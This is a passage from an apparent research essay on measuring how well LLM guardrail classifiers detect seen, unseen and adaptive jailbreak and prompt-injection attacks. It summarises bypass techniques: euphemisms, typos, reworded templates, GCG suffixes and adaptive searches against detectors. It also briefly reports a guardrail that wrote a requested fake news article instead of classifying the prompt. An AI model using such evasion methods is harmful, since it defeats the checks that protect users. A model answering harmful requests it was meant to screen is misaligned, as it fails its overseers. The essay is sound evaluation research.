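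By contrast, removing overlapping prompts changed the scores of a Russian and English guardrail only slightly. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, found that 21.3% of the prompts in one English benchmark overlapped with their training data. Removing the 199 exact matches left F1 at 0.823, and a much stricter cut lowered it only to 0.809. The largest change in any of their eleven checks was a fall in detection from 80.6% to 78.4% on a set of attacks, and that check removed a whole attack family along with the copied text. Removing copies from the test does not undo the training on them, so the remaining prompts may also have been easier than new ones. Still, the audit shows that high overlap need not mean a badly inflated score. Only a similar audit of Qwen3Guard's training data could show how much of its gap comes from contamination.

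The new prompts also have a different style. Requests in JailbreakBench tend to be blunt, whereas Young's often sound like something a consultant or graduate student might ask. This distribution shift could lower detection even if a classifier had never trained on any test prompt. *Baszta* reports an effect of this kind on a benchmark that marks which prompts wrap the request in role-play or fiction. The wrapped and plain prompts had similar shares of harmful requests, and no prompts in either group matched the training data. Detection by Sójka, an older Polish classifier, fell from 43.8% on plain prompts to 33.1% on wrapped ones. Baszta had trained on synthetic jailbreak-style prompts, and its detection fell only from 58.6% to 55.1%. The difference between the two drops is only just distinguishable from chance, but it suggests that familiarity with a style can help even when the individual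 prompts are new.

Some prompts are harder to classify than others, whether or not they have been published. Young chose framings that he expected to work, and says this may have biased the set. His results also show that difficulty varies widely among public prompts. Across the guardrails combined, 7.8% to 24.4% of harmful prompts in the JailbreakBench categories were let through, compared with 45.9% of the jailbreaks collected from users. Those jailbreaks had been public for about two years, so novelty cannot explain the difference. For the new prompts, the share was 74% to 88% in the five categories he reports, but there is no independent measure of how hard they would be for a classifier that had trained on similar ones.

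Disputed labels are a more awkward problem. One new prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks how common poisons affect the body, for a toxicology exam. A third asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. Young places the first two among "boundary cases", and the counts in his dataset table add up only if all ten of those cases are supposed to be refused. A guardrail therefore loses a point for allowing the question about household chemicals, although allowing it is arguably correct.

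Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for agreement among the people who labeled the new prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Oblakov and colleagues cite values of 0.55 to 0.72 for the dataset behind WildGuard. High agreement shows that the labelers understood the same rules, but not that the guardrails' developers use those rules. Qwen Team points out in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that developers' definitions differ widely. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. When the team counted controversial prompts as unsafe, the 8B model's F1 on one benchmark was 91.4, and when they counted them as safe it was 76.0. On another benchmark, counting them as safe gave a score 13.9 points higher. Young describes a parser for safe and unsafe verdicts and does not mention the third label.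 If Qwen3Guard labeled many of his professionally framed prompts "controversial", the treatment of that label could explain part of the model's gap.

The accuracy of a system that reads its policy from documents can still depend on which documents it uses. *CourtGuard* (2026) has language models argue over whether a text breaks written safety rules before another model decides. With one underlying model, its accuracy on HarmBench was 80.0% with only the MLCommons standard and 85.2% with its full set of policy documents.

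Bad labels alone could explain Qwen3Guard's lower detection rate on the new prompts only if Young had mislabeled more than 80 of the 135. Qwen3Guard flagged at most 49 of them. Even if all of those were attacks, a true detection rate of 90%, as on the public set, would mean that only about 54 of the 135 were real attacks. That much mislabeling seems unlikely, although one of his examples of a research-framed attack, a request for ways to "detect and mitigate" a disinformation campaign, is on its face a defensive question. He withheld detailed templates to prevent misuse, which also prevents others from relabeling the set.

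Finally, the testing setup affects scores. When Young gave five of the guardrails the same prompts under seven instruction templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1.0 point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. That spread is about as large as ShieldGemma 2B's detection gap. The setup was the same for public and new prompts, so it does not produce a gap by itself, but a badly chosen template could affect one type of prompt more than the other.

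### Why a small gap can be a bad sign

Young argues that generalization, not overall accuracy, should be the main measure of a guardrail. He suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely, because their gaps are the smallest. But these two guardrails misclassified 34% and 36% of the harmless prompts, while none of the others misclassified more than 12%.

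A classifier that flags inputs at random has no detection gap, because it catches the same share of public and new attacks. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B does better than that, but it caught only half of the attacks and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless prompts. IBM's larger model, Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, has a gap of 31 to 40 points but is clearly better on these results. It caught 82% to 83% of the public attacks and 43% to 50% of the new ones, and wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless prompts. The two models caught about the same share of new attacks, and the larger model's gap is large because it caught many more of the public ones, so a buyer who ranked the two by gap would choose the worse model.

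Ranking classifiers by gap would reward vendors for doing worse on seen attacks, since that is the easiest way to shrink the gap. The paired report avoids this as long as readers look first at the detection rate on unseen attacks and the false-positive rate, and use the gap to judge how far to trust the detection rate on seen attacks.

The 6.5-point gap for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B also leaves out how much its performance may depend on the way an operator handles outputs without a readable verdict. In his error analysis, Young writes that the guardrail let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, although it classified just 49.9% of them correctly. The remaining 38% were probably outputs that his parser could not read as a verdict. Some came from what he calls "helpful mode", in which the guardrail answered the prompt instead of classifying it. In one case it wrote the fake news article that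 the user had asked for. The error analysis also gives the share of harmless prompts blocked as 25.7% rather than 34%, presumably for the same reason. If so, an operator who blocked every input without a readable verdict would stop about 87% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless prompts. An operator who let those inputs through would stop about 50% of the attacks and 26% of the harmless prompts.

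### Known requests in altered form

Altering known prompts gives better control over what changes. The request stays the same and only its form is new, so an altered prompt falls somewhere between seen and unseen. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrail models this way, along with two versions of Mistral, a general language model, instructed to act as guardrails. They took 100 plainly unsafe requests from a public test suite and altered them with typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and euphemisms. They also placed the requests inside published jailbreaks. As a control, they applied nearly all of the same changes, but not the euphemisms, to 100 safe requests.

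Small changes to a request were often enough to get it past a guardrail. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the time, missed 1% of the original requests and 32% after the researchers reworded them as euphemisms. With one typo in each keyword, it missed between 6% and 13%, depending on the type of typo. An attacker who tried all five types would get 20% of the requests past it.

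The Granite Guardian models seemed much more robust until the researchers examined the safe requests:

| Change to the request | Granite Guardian 3 8B: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian 3 8B: safe flagged | Llama Guard 3 8B: unsafe missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| One wrong letter per keyword | 1% | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| Vowels removed from keywords | 1% | 59% | 22% | 2% |
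| Letters replaced by similar symbols | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Letters replaced by Unicode numbers | 0% | 100% | 71% | 48% |
| Published jailbreak templates | 0% | 53% | 10% | 8% |

Granite Guardian 3 8B flagged all the unsafe requests written in Unicode numbers, but it also flagged all the safe ones, so it was evidently not responding to their content. It flagged no requests written in Morse code. If the test had included only unsafe requests, the Unicode result would have looked like perfect generalization to a new encoding. An operator may accept blocking Unicode numbers, since few users have an innocent reason to type them, but blocking a quarter of safe requests because of a typo is harder to justify.

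One experiment by Bassani and Sanchez comes close to isolating the effect of novelty. DeepInception is a published jailbreak that asks the model to write a story in which characters invent further stories, with the harmful request buried inside. Even when the most successful of five settings was used for each request, it got at most 2% of unsafe requests past any of the four Granite Guardian models. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the template but kept its logic, and the same four models missed between 29% and 98% of the unsafe requests. The researchers conclude that the developers of Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma may have trained their models on DeepInception or something similar.

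The rise in misses is weak evidence that Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma had trained on the original DeepInception template, because the new wording was more effective against 14 of the 15 models. Llama Guard 3 8B went from missing 15% to missing 68%, and Llama Guard Defensive, a version by NVIDIA, went from 9% to 97%. As far as Bassani and Sanchez could tell from published accounts, neither had trained on adversarial attacks, so the reworded template may just be a better attack. The results on safe requests are stronger evidence about Granite Guardian. Its models flagged at least 92% of safe requests in the original template in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting, which suggests that they had learned to recognize the template. The ShieldGemma models flagged none, so there is less evidence that they had trained on it. A test of safe requests in the reworded template would have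 helped, but the paper does not report one.

The researchers say their tests can reveal weaknesses but not establish robustness, because the 100 unsafe requests are so blatant. They also ran adaptive attacks, using an automated method called GCG to search for meaningless endings that made each guardrail miss a request. Adding a single token (a word or piece of a word) worked 44.5% of the time on average.

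### A matched-pair design

A test that separates novelty from the other causes would use pairs of prompts with the same request, difficulty and label, and the classifier would have seen only one prompt in each pair. None of the work above includes exactly this test, but *LinguaGuardBench*, a benchmark for guardrails that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, has most of the necessary controls. Its developers, Demirkiran and Ernstberger, describe it in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which tests whether the language of the user's request affects the verdict. They took 1,220 labeled steps from recorded agent sessions and translated the user's request into five languages. They kept everything else byte-for-byte identical, including the proposed action and its label, so a changed verdict could not be due to a different attack or a disputed label.

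They also measured how often verdicts change when the wording stays the same. As a placebo, they altered only the spaces in the English request, and they ran each guardrail hosted by a cloud provider three times. They subtracted the placebo's effect from that of translation. Two language models checked that each rewrite preserved the task, people reviewed most of the rewrites, and the team froze the files before testing. As a further control, they tested six kinds of English rewording. None changed the verdicts of any general-purpose model by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond the placebo, while translation into Swahili changed one specialized guardrail's verdicts by 10.5 points.

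Such controls matter because rewording alone can have a large effect in other settings. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers and tested six guardrails on the paraphrases. Among answers that a guardrail had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. For answers it had confidently rated safe, the reverse happened less than 1% of the time. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some may have become milder. Still, if a classifier performed worse on reworded prompts than on public ones, part of the drop could come from this kind of instability rather than from reliance on memorized prompts.

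To adapt the design to novelty, testers could write two versions of each attack and toss a coin. The developer would receive one version to include in training, and the testers would keep the other. Both versions make the same request, so the class mix is identical. Because chance decides which version the developer gets, differences in difficulty and doubtful labels should even out over many pairs. The seen-unseen gap is then

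gap = (pairs where only the seen version is caught − pairs where only the unseen version is caught) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a classifier catches both versions in 110 of 200 pairs, only the seen version in 50, only the unseen version in 10, and neither in 30. Its detection rates are 80% for seen versions and 60% for unseen versions, a gap of 20 percentage points. The 140 pairs with the same result for both versions cancel out when the rates are subtracted, including those in which the attack was too easy or too hard to be informative.

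Each attack should also be paired with a harmless prompt that uses the same wording. Some developers, including Qwen Team, already train on such prompts. Testing a classifier on them would show whether it recognizes the harm or just the template, as it did with Granite Guardian.

The gap measures memorization of particular prompts if the two versions are paraphrases, and reliance on the template if they use different templates with the same logic. Testers could instead randomly assign whole attack families, but with only a few dozen families, the two groups may differ in difficulty. In that case, testers would need an adjustment like the one Kang and colleagues made for images, which compares each result with what a defense trained on that attack can achieve.

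The design needs a developer willing to train on the testers' prompts. Without one, testers can run both versions of the prompts through reference classifiers that were trained on neither, and subtract the reference classifiers' average drop in performance from the product's drop. The comparison of Granite Guardian with the Llama Guard models is a crude example of this method. The comparison also shows the method's weakness, since outsiders have to trust developers' accounts of what their classifiers were trained on.

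## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the classifier

Most of the tests so far use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing a request until something gets through. Security researchers therefore judge a defense by how it does against the strongest attacker they can find, and assume this attacker knows how the defense works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for that assumption in an 1883 study of military ciphers. The assumption suits classifiers too, because designs leak and attackers can often practice on the same product their target uses.

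Even simple retrying helps an attacker a lot. The invented classifier from the first section catches 95% of seen attacks and 60% of unseen ones. If someone tries five unseen attacks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is

1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 92%

With five seen attacks, the chance is 23%. Similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figures would usually be lower. But this attacker, unlike an adaptive one, learns nothing between attempts.

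Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a single successful attack proves a defense can be bypassed, but to prove it secure, its developers would have to show that no attack works.

### The lesson from image classifiers

The early evidence comes from computer vision. By 2017 researchers had proposed many detectors for adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually imperceptibly, to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew only its design and training method.

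Carlini and Wagner trained two of the detectors on attacked pictures of handwritten digits. In a fixed test on attacked pictures not used in training, the detectors caught about 98%. They also caught attacks aimed at a specific wrong label after training only on attacks that accepted any wrong label. But attacks designed for these two detectors succeeded 100% of the time, and the attacker only had to alter the pictures about 10% more. On small color photographs, the detectors did poorly even on the fixed test, flagging 40% of clean images when they caught 70% of attacks.

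None of the other eight detectors held up against a fully informed attacker either, although some made the attacker's job slightly harder.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. Standard attacks on images follow the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient missing, random or useless. This stopped the standard attacks, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. The team defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One defense had 80% accuracy under its developers' own attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that ordinary adversarial training achieved without the defense.

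After that, the share of developers who ran adaptive attacks on their own defenses rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still pushed the accuracy of all 13 recent defenses they selected well below what the developers had claimed, using only techniques already in the literature. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing.

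The situation in computer vision has not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training still helps, but its protection does not carry over well to other kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues measured this with their unforeseen attacks.

### Twelve defenses for language models

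Researchers working on language models mostly went back to testing against fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attackers. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own papers. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

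Four of the 12 are stand-alone detectors. The team tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks while injections hidden in the data try to redirect it. The adaptive attacker was an automated search that received the detector's score and verdict after each attempt and could make up to 800 queries. These are the results when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

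| Detector | Attack success, fixed template | Attack success, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest case of false reassurance, since it stopped every fixed attack but failed in 71% of cases when the attacker adapted. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed template, and ProtectAI only halved it, so a buyer could have seen their weakness without an adaptive test. PIGuard was stronger than these three, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no detector.

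Part of the jump between the two attack columns comes from the number of attempts. The fixed template is a single attack, while the search counts as successful if any of its attempts works. The study does not separate the effect of retrying from the effect of learning.

On another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template failed every time, even with no detector, so a static test on this model would have given all four products a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases both with no detector and with Prompt Guard 2, and in 49% with PIGuard.

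Knowing a defense's design can help an attacker considerably. Another of the 12 defenses, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a decoy task and compares the two runs to expose injections. On the Llama-3.3-70B model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON and in 95% with full information about the method.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people might work on a scenario that the search tried only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a dedicated individual, which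 qualifies the earlier conclusion that adaptive testing needs a human expert each time. A vendor that relied on the search alone would still have missed attacks in nearly a third of the scenarios.

### Measuring the static-to-adaptive gap

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares the most successful static attack against each defense with the most successful adaptive attack. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On a Llama model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

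These numbers come from different sets of test cases. The team ran the static attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks took too many resources to run on that many, so the team used 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

The results for the undefended models help to separate the two effects. This table gives attack success rates averaged over five static and six adaptive attacks:

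| Defense | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |

With no defense, static and adaptive attacks succeeded about equally often on average. PIGuard cut the number of successful static attacks on Qwen by nine-tenths but did not reduce the number of successful adaptive ones. That number was slightly higher than with no defense, but the difference means little with only 40 cases. Prompt Guard cut static successes by about 70% and adaptive ones by 13%. The choice of cases can hardly explain this pattern, because the undefended model faced the same 40 cases. The filters evidently recognized the fixed templates but missed most reworded versions.

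He and colleagues do not establish whether the filters' developers had trained on the static attacks. Their study therefore measures the drop in performance from static to adaptive attacks, which may differ from the drop from unseen to adaptive attacks. Nobody in this literature has yet measured performance on seen, unseen and adaptive attacks with the same classifier and the same requests.

### Whether a fixed unseen set reassures falsely

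Nasr and colleagues' criticism of static tests applies to both the seen and unseen halves of a paired report, because attacks held out of training are also a fixed list. They argue that public test sets are small and that developers overfit to them. Attackers have open-ended options, so real attacks will always fall outside these test sets. In most of machine learning, a system that has overfitted to known cases is still partly useful, but a security product can't rely on attackers to send it familiar cases. Nasr and colleagues write that success on static tests gives "only a false sense of security", and that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

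*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that a detector which does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade. It also cites an evaluation by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight injection defenses tested.

The two digit detectors from 2017 support the objection well. A paired report on them would have shown excellent figures for both seen and unseen attacks, even though an informed attacker would have beaten them every time.

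A low unseen score is informative, even though the objection is right that a high one can't establish security. An informed attacker can always fall back on the attacks in the fixed set, so a classifier's detection rate against a competent adaptive attacker should be no higher than its rate on that set. The seen and unseen rates are therefore both upper limits on the adaptive rate, and the unseen rate is usually lower. Carlini and Wagner test detectors against an unaware attacker first for the same reason. A detector that fails that test will also fail against an informed attacker, so the more demanding test is unnecessary. Qwen3Guard's poor results on Young's new prompts, for example, would be enough to show a buyer that there was a problem, without an adaptive attack.

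Many attackers also make little effort to adapt. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful in practice against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A fixed unseen set is a reasonable way to estimate performance against someone who copies a new jailbreak from a forum.

The more practical difficulty is that the result of an adaptive test depends on the tester as well as the product. In the first study above, PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks better than Prompt Guard on all four language models. In the study by He and colleagues, it did worse on both models tested. The two teams used the same benchmark but different language models, attacks and numbers of cases, so both results may be correct, but they would not help a buyer much in choosing between the two products. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare defenses.

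In their competition, a higher share of participants' submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 switched on than without it on five of the six language models. On one version of Gemini, the share was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make an agent that much easier to hijack, so the participants who attacked the filtered agents probably differed in skill or persistence from those who attacked the unfiltered ones.

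Results are especially hard to interpret when developers attack their own defense. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for an adaptive search against the detector it introduces. A paper by He and colleagues reports average adaptive success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% against its own new defense. Both results may hold up, but so far they resemble the developers' own tests of defenses that Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

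*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test in which a language model reworded jailbreaks to evade one component of the system, and the system's overall detection rate improved. This result calls for caution, because the rewording was evidently a weak attack on the whole system. An attacker who saw detection improve would go back to the original wording. For images, Athalye and colleagues similarly warn that if a supposedly stronger attack does worse than a weaker one, the tester has not found the best attack.

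A fixed set avoids these problems. Anyone can run it on ten products for little money, repeat it after an update and get comparable numbers. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, explicitly covers only attackers who get no feedback. Fomin treats tests on held-out datasets and adaptive attacks as complementary checks before release, the first for distribution shift and the second for resistance to an opponent. This division seems right, provided vendors do not present the figure for unseen attacks as a worst case.

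### Effort as a third figure

If a skilled attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, the success rate is little help in comparing defenses. Some researchers therefore measure how much work the attacker needs to succeed. A paired report could include this as a third figure, measured in queries, hours, computation or money.

In the AgentDojo table, the search needed a median of 13 queries to succeed with no detector, 21 with Prompt Guard 2 and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate PIGuard's effect. Even so, 46 automated queries would not delay a determined attacker for long.

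The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how many hours of expert time it takes to break a system's safeguards. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, and they have found one in every system they have tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. The two attacks worked about equally well once found, so an attack success rate would not have shown the roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

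Such times apply only to the kind of request the testers tried. Xander Davies of AISI said in a talk that his team needed about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). He called time to break "a pretty rough metric". His team has also developed more sophisticated attacks as defenses have improved, which makes times from different years hard to compare. AISI attacks whole systems, so its times depend on the model's own refusals as well as the classifier.

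The 10-minute result came from an attack that was already public, whereas the seven-hour result required a new jailbreak. Much of the improvement may therefore come from blocking known attacks. An effort figure can also go out of date quickly. If the new jailbreak leaked and the developer did not block it, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

Computation is easier to standardize than expert time. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of two models, one of which complies with a harmful request immediately and the other on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. The team instead plots success against the computation used so far, and summarizes the curve with one number:

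compute to 50% risk = the lowest average computation per request at which attacks have succeeded on at least half of the requests

They tested language models' own refusals, with no separate classifier, but the same measure would work for a guarded system. One comparison involves two versions of a Qwen model of the same size, one of which had extra safety training. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations:

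| Type of attack | Success, standard | Success, safety-trained | Compute to 50% risk, standard | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient-based search | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

The safety training increased the effort an attacker needed for the first two types of attack and reduced it for the third. An effort figure therefore depends on the attack as much as a success rate does, and a vendor could choose the attack that makes its product look hardest to break. The attack that matters is the one that succeeds with the least effort, which for both versions was the use of ready-made templates.

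Measuring computation this way also makes large models look harder to attack. Gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on one with half a billion parameters. The total includes the computation used to run the target model, and the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of the difference probably comes from its size. When attackers reach a model over the internet, the provider does the computation needed to run it.

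An estimate in money would be easier for a customer to understand. FAR.AI, a research organization, published such estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Among four leading models, the highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest.

Researchers disagree about whether the effort an attack takes should count at all in measuring robustness. Athalye and colleagues write that if two defenses are equally robust, but an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, the extra time does not make the second more robust. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large resources, and say that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. Ehghaghi and colleagues answer that real attackers have budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it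 is worth.

Seven hours of expert work would put off most people who want to send spam, but probably not a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon. An effort figure is useful in both cases if it comes with details of who attacked, what they knew about the classifier, what feedback they received, which requests they tried and when they stopped. If the testers gave up after 800 queries, the result should be reported as "more than 800", because a better attacker might have succeeded with the next one.

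## What the gap predicts about later attacks

A buyer who reads a paired report mainly wants to know how well the classifier will detect attacks that appear after the purchase. A researcher could test whether the report helps by comparing the seen and unseen detection rates that many vendors published at release with the failures found over the following year or so. No published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence is one detector tracked through ten months of jailbreaks, a few products with both a pre-release score and a later public result, and some older research on image classifiers.

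A proper study would need a fair number of products, because with only ten classifiers, the correlation between the unseen rate at release and the later detection rate would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The researcher would also have to track versions, since vendors retrain their classifiers after release, and account for differences in how many attackers each product attracts.

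The gap's ability to predict performance on later attacks would need to be tested separately from that of the two rates behind it. Suppose two classifiers both catch 60% of unseen attacks, but one catches 95% of seen attacks and the other 65%, so their gaps are 35 and 5 points. Nobody knows whether the classifier with the larger gap would do worse on next year's attacks, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

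### How detection depends on the mix of attacks

If a share u of the incoming attacks is unseen, then

expected detection = (1 − u) × seen rate + u × unseen rate = seen rate − u × gap

The gap is therefore the number of points that detection loses as the traffic goes from all seen attacks to all unseen ones. For the invented classifier from the first section, with rates of 95% and 60%, the formula gives:

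| Share of attacks that is unseen | Expected detection | Misses per 1,000 attacks | Misses that are unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 85 | 40 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 225 | 200 |
| 100% | 60% | 400 | 400 |

When only a tenth of the attacks are unseen, they already account for almost half of the misses.

To use the formula as a forecast, a vendor has to assume that future unseen attacks will be about as hard to detect as the ones in the test set. It also has to know u, which is difficult because it doesn't notice the attacks that get through. In the second row of the table, the classifier flags 855 seen attacks and 60 unseen ones. A vendor that looked only at flagged attacks would estimate u at 6.6% instead of 10%.

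Attackers also have some control over u. If a classifier blocks nearly every published jailbreak, attackers have more reason to look for new ones. Improving the seen rate could therefore raise u, which would cancel some of the expected benefit. For an attacker who uses only new methods, u is 100% and the seen rate is irrelevant.

### Why repeated tries are not independent

The 92% chance that at least one of five unseen attacks on this classifier succeeds, calculated in the previous section, assumes that the results are independent. They usually aren't, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. In the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran on their prototype, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest.

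Suppose the classifier blocks half of all requests 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average detection rate is still 60%. Someone who makes five tries at the same request now succeeds at least once with probability

½ × (1 − 0.90⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.30⁵) ≈ 70%

This kind of variation always lowers the figure for someone who retries blindly, because many of their tries go to requests that almost never work.

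Dependence between steps helps an attacker who needs many successes instead of one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their classifiers with a model of a 50-step scientific process. Based on their most successful participant's results, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting fully detailed help with each step and a 40% chance of getting half the detail. If the steps are independent, the classifiers cut the chance of completing the process by a factor of about 100,000. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real steps depend on one another.

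The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If a single jailbreak gives full detail on every step 60% of the time and half the detail on every step the other 40%, the chance of completing the process falls by only about 40%. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks of this kind.

### A detector followed through ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues measured a rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, which is the most direct evidence on how well a release score reflects later performance. Their data contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The team simulated the other 3,000 using 76 templates from a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favoring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising totals,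 and added a harmful request to each.

Retraining almost eliminated the decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained only on the first month caught 95.8% of the later jailbreaks, and 94.5% of those in the last month. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% of the later jailbreaks. Using the detector's own predictions as labels for the new prompts worked as well as using human labels. Jailbreaks evidently changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognize most of the next week's.

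Retraining the detector on its own labels was less reliable when it started with little data. With one week of initial training data instead of a month, and a false-positive rate of 1%, the fixed detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks. Retraining on its own labels lowered this to 97.5% when done weekly and 96.3% when done every two months. With human labels, detection stayed at 99.7% or better. A vendor that promises regular updates should therefore say where its labels come from.

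Retraining also did little to prepare the detector for a sudden change in attacks. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods absent from their record, GCG and AutoDAN. Among the prompts that produced harmful output, the retrained detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. A slower method, which inserts known harmful requests into a suspected jailbreak and checks whether a language model answers them, caught 79% and 51%, respectively.

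A hypothetical paired report for this detector from the spring of 2023, with automated attacks as the unseen set, might have shown a miss rate of 0.2% on seen attacks and nearly 90% on unseen ones. The actual miss rate nine months later was 5.5%. The mixture formula gives that result if about 6% of the later attacks were as hard as the automated ones, but nobody could have known that share in advance. This calculation is rough because the figures for automated attacks come from the retrained detector. A set of newly written role-play prompts would have given a much lower miss rate on unseen attacks and perhaps a better forecast, but it would not have revealed the detector's most serious weakness.

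The slow drift may also be partly due to what the record leaves out. Piet and colleagues included only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it.

Meta's model card for Prompt Guard reports a 97.5% detection rate on a new English dataset, with a 3.9% false-positive rate. In the same study, Prompt Guard caught 86.9% of jailbreaks in the 2023 record at a 1% false-positive rate. The stricter threshold accounts for some of the difference. The attacks are older than the product, so this rough comparison shows how well Meta's figure for unseen attacks carried over to another dataset, not how well it predicted performance on later attacks.

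### Anthropic's classifiers before and after public testing

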